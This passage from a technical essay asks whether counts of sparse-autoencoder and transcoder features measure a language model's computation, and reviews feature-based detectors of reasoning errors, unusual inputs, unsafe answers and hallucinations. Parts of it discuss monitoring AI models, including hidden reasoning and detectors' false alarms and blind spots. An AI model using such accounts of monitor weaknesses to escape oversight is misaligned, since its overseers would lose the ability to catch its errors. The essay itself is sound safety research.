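| 3. The next word is "Italy" | 80% | – | 0.80 |
| 4. European countries | 5% | 4% | 0.082 |
| 5. Travel | 5% | 3% | 0.074 |
| 6. Ancient history | 4% | 2% | 0.056 |
| 7. English text | 3% | 1% | 0.038 |
| 8. Short sentence | 2% | 0% | 0.020 |
| 9. Formal style | 1% | 0% | 0.010 |
| 10. Start of a document | 0% | 0% | 0 |

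The Rome feature has no direct effect on the output, but it supplies 60% of the input to feature 3, which supplies 80% of the output, so its influence is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The ten features' influences add up to 1.80. The two strongest features account for 71% of that total and the three strongest (features 1, 2 and 3) for 84%, so an 80% cutoff keeps three of the ten. A 90% cutoff would keep five and a 95% cutoff six. This count therefore depends on the cutoff, much as the active feature count depends on the sparsity setting.

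Because the cutoff is a share, doubling every contribution leaves the count unchanged. This removes one way a vector's length can distort the count, although the transcoders still determine which features are active.

The count also rises with the number of sequential steps in a calculation, roughly as the hypothesis requires. If five features form a chain and each is the only input to the next, each has an influence of 1, and an 80% cutoff keeps four of them. With ten features in the chain, it keeps eight. But the cutoff omits features that the chain needs, so a share of influence is only a rough guide to what the answer needs.

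Keeping attention fixed leaves out more, because the attribution graph then includes the content that attention moves between tokens but not the computation that determines where the model attends. In the chains of assignments described earlier, such as "a = 7, b = a, c = b", the model has to find which letter leads to which, and it probably does much of this by attending to the right earlier token.

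### Graphs of correct and wrong reasoning steps

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues used statistics of attribution graphs to detect mistakes in written reasoning. They trained a TopK transcoder for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They then ran the model on Boolean and arithmetic expressions and the word problems in GSM8K, and built a graph for each step of its solutions.

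The researchers checked each Boolean and arithmetic step in two ways. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged whether the step was correct, and a program tested whether the expression still had the same value after it. They kept the step only if the two checks agreed on whether it was correct. For GSM8K, they used only the larger model. Its judgements matched those of human annotators 84.1% of the time in a sample of Boolean and arithmetic steps. They discarded all steps after the first mistake in a solution, because a later calculation can be correct but use a wrong number. Wrong steps made up 0.2% of the Boolean steps, 1.2% of the arithmetic steps and 6.6% of the GSM8K steps.

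A classifier learned to predict from the graph statistics whether a step was wrong. The researchers measured its performance mainly by AUROC, which is the chance, in per cent, that it ranks a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing gives 50. They also tested each classifier on the tasks it had not seen in training:

| Method | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
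| Graphs, trained on Boolean | 75.87 | 69.59 | 44.37 |
| Graphs, trained on arithmetic | 61.58 | 92.47 | 57.04 |
| Graphs, trained on GSM8K | 45.77 | 55.11 | 70.17 |
| Output entropy | 53.56 | 60.03 | 56.67 |
| Best method without graphs | 58.81 | 76.45 | 62.55 |

A classifier trained and tested on the same task did better than every method that didn't use graphs. It did much better than output entropy, so the graphs contain information about errors beyond the model's uncertainty over the next token. But on GSM8K, the arithmetic classifier reached only 57.04, and the Boolean one did worse than guessing. If wrong steps were mainly those that needed more computation, and the graph statistics measured this, a classifier trained on one task should have worked reasonably well on the others. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks have different patterns.

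Finding the features that cause errors is also different from measuring difficulty. In one solution, when evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the last 7. Setting a single multiplication feature to zero corrected the mistake. In another, it misread the minus sign in −(5 + (4 × 9)), and strengthening a multiplication feature corrected that. So a feature can cause an error by being too strong or too weak, and neither means the step needs an unusual amount of computation.

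### What the total number of active features contributes

Zhao and colleagues found that the total number of active features differed between correct and wrong steps on GSM8K (p < 0.001), with an effect they describe as medium to large. By the usual convention, that is 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations. If both distributions are roughly normal and equally wide, the total alone would have an AUROC of about 64 to 71, compared with 70.17 for the full classifier.

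The total feature count may mostly measure the length of the text. The transcoders keep 128 features per token in each of 32 layers. If the total includes every token up to the end of the step, each token adds 4,096 features, so longer steps and later steps in a solution would have larger totals.

Several properties of the data could make the text longer for wrong steps. The labelling rules for GSM8K count introductory phrases at the start of a solution, such as "Let's solve this step by step", as correct steps. Everything after the first mistake is discarded, so a wrong step is always the last one kept from its solution. In the arithmetic task, longer expressions also lead to more mistakes. The model's final answer was right for 94.83% of expressions with three operators and 52.8% of those with ten.

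Zhao and colleagues report no comparison at equal text lengths. A classifier given only the number of tokens and the step's position would show how much length can explain.

The number of features left after pruning is less directly tied to length, because each graph includes at most 4,096 features before pruning. The researchers tested groups of statistics by removing one group at a time, but this doesn't isolate either count:

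| Group removed | What it contains | AUROC on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.47 |
| Global statistics | total active features, features left after pruning, top probability, output entropy | 89.62 |
| Node statistics | feature strengths, influence scores, number of features in each layer | 88.31 |
| Topological statistics | edges, density, central nodes, path lengths | 90.89 |

Removing the global statistics lowers performance by 2.85 points. Some or all of that drop could come from losing the output probability and entropy, which are in the same group. The drop could also understate how much the feature counts matter, because the node statistics still include the number of features in each layer, and these add up to a total.

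The graphs also start too late to measure the computation a step required, because the researchers built each one at the step's last token. After the model has written "14 + 7 = 21", a graph built at that point traces the influences on the token after 21. To count the features that the result depends on, the graph would have to start from the prediction made at the equals sign.

A further test used the last token of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step in question. The AUROC fell from 92.47 to 85.95 on arithmetic but stayed about the same on GSM8K, at 70.32. Nearly all of the information about errors in the word problems was therefore available before the calculation. This information could come from the problem, the position in the solution or the model's plans for the step, but is hard to attribute to the amount of computation in the step itself.

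### Removing activity until performance falls

Attribution graphs estimate a feature's influence without testing the effect of removing it. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues tested removal in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, using the coordinates of vectors in the feed-forward blocks instead of dictionary features. They kept the largest coordinates until their absolute values reached at least a chosen share of the vector's total, and set the rest to zero. For a vector with absolute values 8, 6, 3, 2 and 1 and a share of 80%, the first three are kept because they add up to 17 out of 20, or 85%, and the other two become zero.

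They define critical sparsity as the largest share of coordinates they could set to zero while the model kept at least 99% of its accuracy. The table gives their averages for the vectors inside the feed-forward blocks of Gemma 3, where critical sparsity was highest. The last column is the remaining share multiplied by the length of the vector.

| Model | Coordinates | Critical sparsity | Coordinates kept |
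|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 50.2% | about 3,440 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 58.6% | about 4,240 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 69.5% | about 4,690 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 74.1% | about 5,570 |

Larger models can have a larger share of their activity removed, but they still need more coordinates per layer. Whether they count as sparser depends on whether a researcher reports the share removed or the number of coordinates needed.

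These limits apply to whole sets of questions, so they don't show how much a single input needs. They also depend on how far ahead the right option is. Suppose removing some coordinates lowers the right option's score by 1 on two multiple-choice questions. If that option was ahead by 3 on one and by 0.5 on the other, only the second answer changes, even if the model did the same amount of computation for both. This could explain why the easier tasks tended to tolerate more removal.

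The activity a model needs for each token can also differ from the activity it needs for a whole answer. When Szatkowski and colleagues removed more activity from a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, its answers on a general knowledge test tended to get longer, and some exceeded the length limit.

In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) estimate how much computation each input needs. They divide a model's computation into edges, one for each feed-forward block and each residual connection at every token, and one for each attention head's link between two tokens. For a 100-token input, a model with 32 layers and 32 heads has about five million edges. Starting from the output, their method adds the edges that carry the largest contributions first. At each size, they measure the difference between the next-token probabilities from the selected edges and those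 from the full model. By their measure, an input needs more computation if this difference shrinks more slowly as they add edges.

In ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, about 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely next token. The measure had an average correlation of 0.22 with output entropy, so uncertain predictions needed somewhat more edges. Rarer predicted tokens again needed more edges, with correlations between −0.45 and −0.22 between token frequency and the measure. Scores for the same inputs had an average correlation of 0.52 between pairs of models, which suggests that the measure reflects the input as well as the particular model.

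The link with entropy may come partly from how Kervadec and colleagues measure the error. The selected edges can reproduce a prediction with 99% on one token just by giving that token a high score. But to reproduce an even split between heads and tails, they have to balance two scores precisely, even though there is nothing to work out about a coin toss. The method also selects edges by size instead of testing each one, so a smaller set might have been enough.

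The count also depends on the unit being counted. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that components rated as important by coarser methods contain many neurons that are irrelevant to the task. For example, if a task depends on 20 of the 1,000 neurons in a component, that component adds 1 to a count of components and 20 to a count of neurons.

### How many parts of the weights an input needs

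Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, count parts of a model's weights instead of features. They split each weight matrix W into a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the incoming vector extends along v and adds a proportional amount along u. The researchers applied this method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Unlike transcoders, the pieces also cover the attention weights, so a count can include the computation that determines where the model attends. Of the 9,972 pieces still in use after training, the model needed an average of 205 per token, about 2%.

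Under their strict definition of need, the unneeded pieces can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, with little change to the output. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a token's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both would seem unnecessary if they were only removed together. But removing either one alone changes the score by 5, so under the strict definition both are needed. To enforce this definition, the training process searches for the combinations of removals that change the output most.

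The definition makes a large difference to the count. After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for the pieces behind this prediction in two ways:

| Requirement | Pieces | Probability of "her" with the other pieces removed | Probability after the most damaging removals found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pieces are enough by themselves | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
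| The prediction also survives damaging removals | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six pieces form two paths. One carries the information that a princess is female, and the other starts from the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. Neither path suppresses the parts of the model that would predict something else, so restoring some of the other pieces can ruin the prediction. Pruning an attribution graph to 80% of the influence doesn't test for this, so it could give a count nearer to 6 than to 150.

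Comparing inputs is difficult even under the strict definition. Predicting "his" after "The prince lost" needed 160 pieces and closing an angle bracket needed 158, both close to the 150 for the princess. But Bushnaq and colleagues set the penalty on the number of pieces to 0.09 for the princess and 0.05 for the prince. A lower penalty tends to keep more pieces, so the difference between 150 and 160 may come from the penalty. A fair comparison of easy and hard inputs would need the same penalty for both.

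The average of 205 pieces is probably too few to reproduce the model's full performance. With only the needed pieces, the model's loss on new text rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level it had reached after about 12% of its original training. A longer search for damaging removals could also find some that change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues would like a more robust decomposition, but not a completely robust one, because a search can exploit random interference from parts of the model that play almost no role.

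### Influence and operations

Bushnaq and colleagues also draw attribution graphs between their pieces, but they point out that these are not computational graphs. A computational graph specifies the operation at each node, so one can use it to calculate the output, whereas an attribution graph gives only the strength of each influence for a single input. Their objection also applies to graphs of transcoder features.

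Two features that combine the same inputs in different ways show why this matters for counting:

t = ReLU(s₁ + s₂)

t = ReLU(s₁ + s₂ − 1.5)

If s₁ and s₂ are both 1, each contributes 1 to the weighted sum in both equations, so the two graphs have the same nodes and edges. But if s₁ drops to 0, the feature in the first equation stays active with a strength of 1, while the one in the second switches off. A count of influential features is the same for both equations, even though the first feature requires only one active input and the second requires both.

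A count of needed pieces also has limits. Bushnaq and colleagues call the description length of the weights in use a proxy for the description length of the computation. The two lengths can differ for the forty coin instructions, because a model could use the same few pieces at every "turn" instruction. The number of distinct pieces would then stay the same however long the list became. Counting every use at every token would reflect the length of the calculation.

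The chains of assignments would be a good test for this kind of count. A researcher could find the pieces that the answer needs at every token of the one-link and three-link prompts, using the same penalty for both, and compare pairs of prompts with similar output entropy. Because the pieces include attention weights, following an extra link should raise the count if it takes extra computation. The four-layer model may not be able to follow three links, so the test would probably need a larger one.

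## Using counts to detect unusual inputs and likely errors

A count of active features could be useful as a warning even if it doesn't measure computation. If the count for an input is far outside the usual range, the input may be of a kind the model handles badly, and a person or another program could check the answer. The warning's usefulness depends on how reliably unusual counts come with errors, whatever the cause.

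Feature counts might help detect reasoning that a model doesn't write down. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. No published study seems to have tested this use.

### Recording what is normal

A warning system based on counts would need four steps:

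1. Run the model on a large sample of ordinary text and record the active feature count of every token at several layers.
2. Group the counts by layer and type of token, such as punctuation, common words, rare words and digits. Find the range that contains 99% of the counts in each group.
3. On a new input, flag every token whose count is above or below the range for its group.
4. Raise an alarm if the share of flagged tokens is larger than in almost any ordinary text of the same length.

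The groups are necessary because rare tokens tend to activate more features than common ones, so a count of 70 might be normal for "ocelot" but far too high for a comma. The last step is necessary because the range is set to exclude 1% of ordinary tokens. If each token fell outside it independently, a 500-token text would average about five flagged tokens at each layer, and over 99% of such texts would have at least one.

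Low counts matter as well as high ones, because a low count can mean that the dictionary misses most of an input's content.

Nobody seems to have published a test of this procedure, but a detector based on a different score shows why one threshold for all inputs isn't enough. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) sorted harmless inputs into clusters and set a single threshold that 5% of all these inputs exceeded. For Llama 3 8B, 98 clusters had at least ten harmless inputs. The threshold flagged none of the harmless inputs in 71 of these clusters and more than half of them in 7 others.

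A researcher would also have to re-measure the normal ranges for every new dictionary. Of two SAEs trained on Gemma 4 26B with the same penalty, one averaged 54 active features after ten passes through the training data, and the other averaged 81 after twenty.

### Counts on shuffled, long and chat texts

The most direct test of counts on unusual inputs is in *From Noise to Narrative* by Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025). They trained ReLU SAEs on ordinary text for every layer of Pythia-160m, then cut texts into pieces of 1 to 30 words and shuffled the pieces. Smaller pieces led to higher counts, and shuffling single words had the largest effect, adding an average of 81 active features at layer 9. They found a similar result when they shuffled small squares of images.

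Shuffling a text keeps every word, so the frequency of single words can't explain the rise in active features. But shuffling breaks up common pairs such as "New York", which could raise the count. It may also change the activation norm. Shuffled text doesn't require a longer calculation, so this result supports using the count to detect unusual inputs, but not to measure how much computation an input demands.

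*Llama Scope* reports two smaller tests of SAEs trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens. The first used 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens. The average count rose from 50 to 55, and the reconstruction error in the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data. Because these SAEs rescale every vector to the same length, the activation norm can't explain the rise. The second test used about 4,000 chat histories and the instruction-tuned version of the model.

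| Change in the input | Model | Effect on the average count |
|---|---|---|
| Single words shuffled | Pythia-160m, layer 9 | 81 more |
| Small image squares shuffled | CLIP vision model, layer 6 | 38 more |
| Texts eight times as long as in SAE training | Llama-3.1-8B | 5 more |
| Chats instead of general text | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | no significant rise, except at the last layer |

How well a threshold separates individual texts depends on how much their counts vary, as well as on the difference in averages. Suppose the counts of ordinary and shuffled texts follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. A rise of 81 in the average then gives an AUROC of 99.8 if the standard deviation is 20, but only 72 if it is 100. For the long documents, a rise of 5 with a standard deviation of 15 would give an AUROC of 59, so the count would be of little use as an alarm.

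### Unusual for the model or only for the SAE

Llama 3.1 can process texts of up to 128,000 tokens, so a document of 8,192 tokens is unusual only for SAEs trained on shorter texts. An alarm based on those SAEs' counts would go off more often on long documents even if the model processed them well. Conversely, the counts hardly changed on the chat texts, even though these differ from the SAEs' training data in source and format and come from a different version of the model.

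To find out which kind of unusual input caused an alarm, a researcher could first check the model's surprisal. If it is no higher than on ordinary text, the input probably resembles the model's training data but not the SAE's.

It is better to train one SAE on equal amounts of ordinary and unusual text than to train a new one only on the unusual text. If the SAE were trained only on unusual text, the sparsity setting would pull its average count back towards a typical value, whatever the model was doing. With equal amounts, both kinds of text are in the training data, so any remaining difference in counts is more likely to come from the activation vectors.

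Suresh, Joseph and colleagues studied the same question by training SAEs on a vision model's activation vectors for 1.3 million images of pure noise. Many of the resulting features responded most strongly to ordinary photographs with a common theme. They conclude that the model imposes familiar concepts on meaningless input. If so, the extra features on scrambled inputs may come partly from the model. However, a random direction in activation space might also pick out photographs that resemble each other, so the conclusion depends on how much better the learned features are at this than random directions.

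### Anomaly detectors that use particular features

An anomaly detector learns what normal inputs look like and flags the rest. Chen, Kur and colleagues built one to find unsafe content, such as answers to harmful requests and to prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It uses only harmless examples:

1. Encode the activation vector at the last token of each harmless answer with a ReLU SAE, and group the codes into 50 to 200 clusters.
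2. Keep only the 25 to 400 features that are active most often.
3. For a new answer, find the nearest cluster and add up the differences between the answer's feature strengths and the cluster's averages.

This distance score can be high even when the number of active features is normal. If a cluster's average strengths are 4, 2 and 0, an answer with strengths of 9, 2 and 0 has the usual two active features but is at a distance of 5 from the average.

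The real data look much like this example. For each cluster, Chen, Kur and colleagues listed the features active on more than half of the harmless answers and those active on more than half of the unsafe ones. The median overlap between the two lists was at least 94% in all six models, so the detector mostly relies on how strongly the features are active. The total count could still differ between harmless and unsafe answers because of rarer features, which the lists leave out, but the common features would add very little to the difference.

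Unusual inputs are often harmless. With its threshold set to flag 5% of familiar harmless answers, the detector flagged between 12% and 92% of the harmless text from two new collections. When the test included this text, the AUROC was below 50 in three of the six models, so harmless new text tended to look more unusual than unsafe text.

Adjusting each cluster's scores using labels for 1% of the unsafe and new harmless examples raised the AUROC to at least 96. But the labelled examples came from the same two collections as the test examples, so a third collection might cause false alarms again.

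Some detectors fix the number of active features, so the count can't help them identify unusual inputs. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use TopK SAEs to find images unlike those in a classifier's training data. They compare an image's code at several layers with the average code for the class that the classifier predicts. On eight collections of unfamiliar images, the average AUROC was 92.4 for a vision transformer, compared with 89.4 for the best of seven other methods. For an older type of network, the advantage was only 0.3 points. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) does something similar for language models, keeping a fixed number of features at each layer and recording only which ones are active.

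### Detectors of false statements

Researchers have also used SAE features to detect hallucinations, which are statements that a model presents as true but that are false or lack support in its sources. In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) used Gemma-2-9B and JumpReLU SAEs from *Gemma Scope* that average about 30 active features per token. They found that the codes of false answers move away from the average code of true answers between layers 23 and 35. From these layers, they selected the 100 features that most strongly favoured the wrong answer over the right one. They then used the strengths of these features to judge new answers with a logistic regression, which computes a probability from a weighted sum.

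The first step uses the squared distance between codes rather than a count of active features. One feature whose strength is off by 10 gives a squared distance of 100, and so do 100 features that are each off by 1. Longer vectors can also increase this distance. The gap between false and true answers grew about 21-fold from layer 23 to layer 35, but a 4.5-fold increase in feature strengths would be enough to cause this.

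The choice of features matters much more than their number. With 100 random features from the same layers, the AUROC on the main test fell from 93 to 76.

Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, built RAGLens, which detects when a model's answer is unfaithful to the documents it was given. RAGLens takes each feature's maximum strength over the answer, selects the features most informative about faithfulness, and adds up the values of a separate learned curve for each one.

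| Detector and test | AUROC | Output entropy | Best rival without an SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluSAE, HaluEval | 92.9 | 54.9 | 84.4 |
| HalluSAE, TriviaQA (not used in training) | 80.4 | 70.9 | 78.9 |
| RAGLens, RAGTruth, Llama 2 7B | 84.1 | 59.1 | 74.6 |
| RAGLens, RAGTruth, Llama 2 13B | 89.6 | 59.1 | 85.0 |
| RAGLens, Dolly, Llama 2 7B | 87.6 | 60.7 | 79.5 |
| RAGLens, Dolly, Llama 2 13B | 85.7 | 60.7 | 84.2 |

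These scores don't support counting, because both detectors depend on particular features. A count would treat two of the features in RAGLens the same, even though they have opposite effects on the estimated risk. One responds to numbers and dates that the documents don't support and raises the risk, while the other responds to words that the documents do support and lowers it.

Counting also discards information that these detectors use. Xiong and colleagues compared feature values from before and after the SAE's activation function, which sets low values to zero. On one test of summaries, accuracy was 68.7% with the values from before the function and 56.4% with those from after it. A count discards even more, because it ignores how large the remaining values are.

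Suresh, Joseph and colleagues found higher counts on shuffled text, but they too used particular features to predict errors. They had Gemma 2B-IT summarise 1,006 articles and another model rate how far each summary departed from its article. A linear model used the features' maximum strengths on the article to predict whether the rating would be above or below the median. It was right 73% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers didn't test whether the total number of active features predicts the rating. Zhao and colleagues included a total in their detector of faulty reasoning steps, but only as one of many statistics.

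### Failure on new kinds of data

A detector can score well on one dataset by using a shortcut. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined RAGTruth, a three-task dataset that was one of those used to test RAGLens. Llama 2 7B made unsupported statements in 86% of its answers when turning structured data into text, compared with 52% for question answering and 46% for summaries. A rule that labeled every data-to-text answer false had an AUROC of 71.2, close to the 74.6 of ReDeEP, the best earlier detector.

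They also trained their own classifiers, including one that used SAE features. The SAE classifier scored 71.1 when trained and tested on RAGTruth, while a logistic regression on the activation vectors scored 79.5. When trained on RAGTruth but tested on a different question-answering dataset, the same two classifiers scored 48.5 and 51.4, no better than guessing.

RAGLens did better than this in some tests. Within single RAGTruth tasks, where the data-to-text shortcut does not help, its AUROC was between 82 and 88 with Llama 2 7B. A version trained on all of RAGTruth reached 80 on AggreFact, a collection of summaries, but one trained on AggreFact reached only 53 on RAGTruth. Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of tasks in RAGTruth. So detectors based on particular features can sometimes transfer to new data, but a good score on one dataset is weak evidence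 that they will.

A total count would be at least as vulnerable to shortcuts. Answers based on structured data probably contain more numbers and names than summaries do, and this could change the count whether or not the answers are true.

### The gain over cheaper signals

Output entropy and the activation norm are available whenever the model runs, while counting features requires an SAE as well. Output entropy was a weak detector of false statements in the table above, so it isn't a difficult rival there. Detectors that use the activation vector directly are much stronger. Chen, Kur and colleagues compared several methods for finding unsafe content, with these averages over five models of at least 8 billion parameters:

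| Method | Uses an SAE | Trained on unsafe examples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average activation vector, adjusted for normal variation | no | no | 89.3 |
| Distance from several typical groups of activation vectors | no | no | 90.3 |
| Distance in feature strengths | yes | no | 90.4 |
| Reconstruction error, with an SAE adapted to each cluster | yes | no | 90.9 |
| Linear probe on the activation vector | no | yes | 97.8 |

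Even with feature strengths, an SAE added at most about half a point to the best score achieved without one. A linear probe, which needs labelled examples of both kinds, did far better. The first four scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose settings such as the number of clusters by comparing AUROCs, which requires unsafe examples. For Ministral 8B, the feature distance scored 91.4 with 50 clusters but only about 77 with 25 or 100.

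A count is worth using only if it improves a detector that already has signals that are easier to compute. A researcher could train one classifier on token type, position, output entropy, activation norm and reconstruction error, and another on the same signals plus the count. The second would need to produce clearly fewer false alarms at the same detection rate, on a kind of data that neither classifier had seen, and with more than one dictionary. Comparing both with a linear probe would show whether the SAE is needed.

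The reduction in false alarms would have to be large, because unusual inputs are rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is unusual, and a detector catches 90% of unusual inputs but also flags 5% of ordinary ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it would flag 90 of the 100 unusual ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary ones. Only about 1.8% of its 5,085 alarms would be correct.

| False alarm rate | False alarms per 100,000 inputs | Share of alarms that are right |
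|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 4% | 3,996 | 2.2% |
| 0.5% | about 500 | 15% |
| 0.09% | about 90 | 50% |

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many unsafe answers at a low false alarm rate. The feature-distance detector had an AUROC of 93.7 on Llama 3 8B, but at a false alarm rate of 5% it caught an average of 46% of unsafe answers across three kinds. If 1 answer in 1,000 were unsafe, about 0.9% of the answers it flagged would be unsafe.

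A count might be more useful as a second check on inputs already flagged by a signal that takes less compute. If it kept 80% of the correct alarms in the first row and only 10% of the false ones, the share of alarms that are correct would rise from 1.8% to about 13%. This works only if the two signals raise false alarms on different inputs. If the first signal is the activation norm and the count rises mainly because activation vectors are longer, the count will also be high for most of the false alarms.
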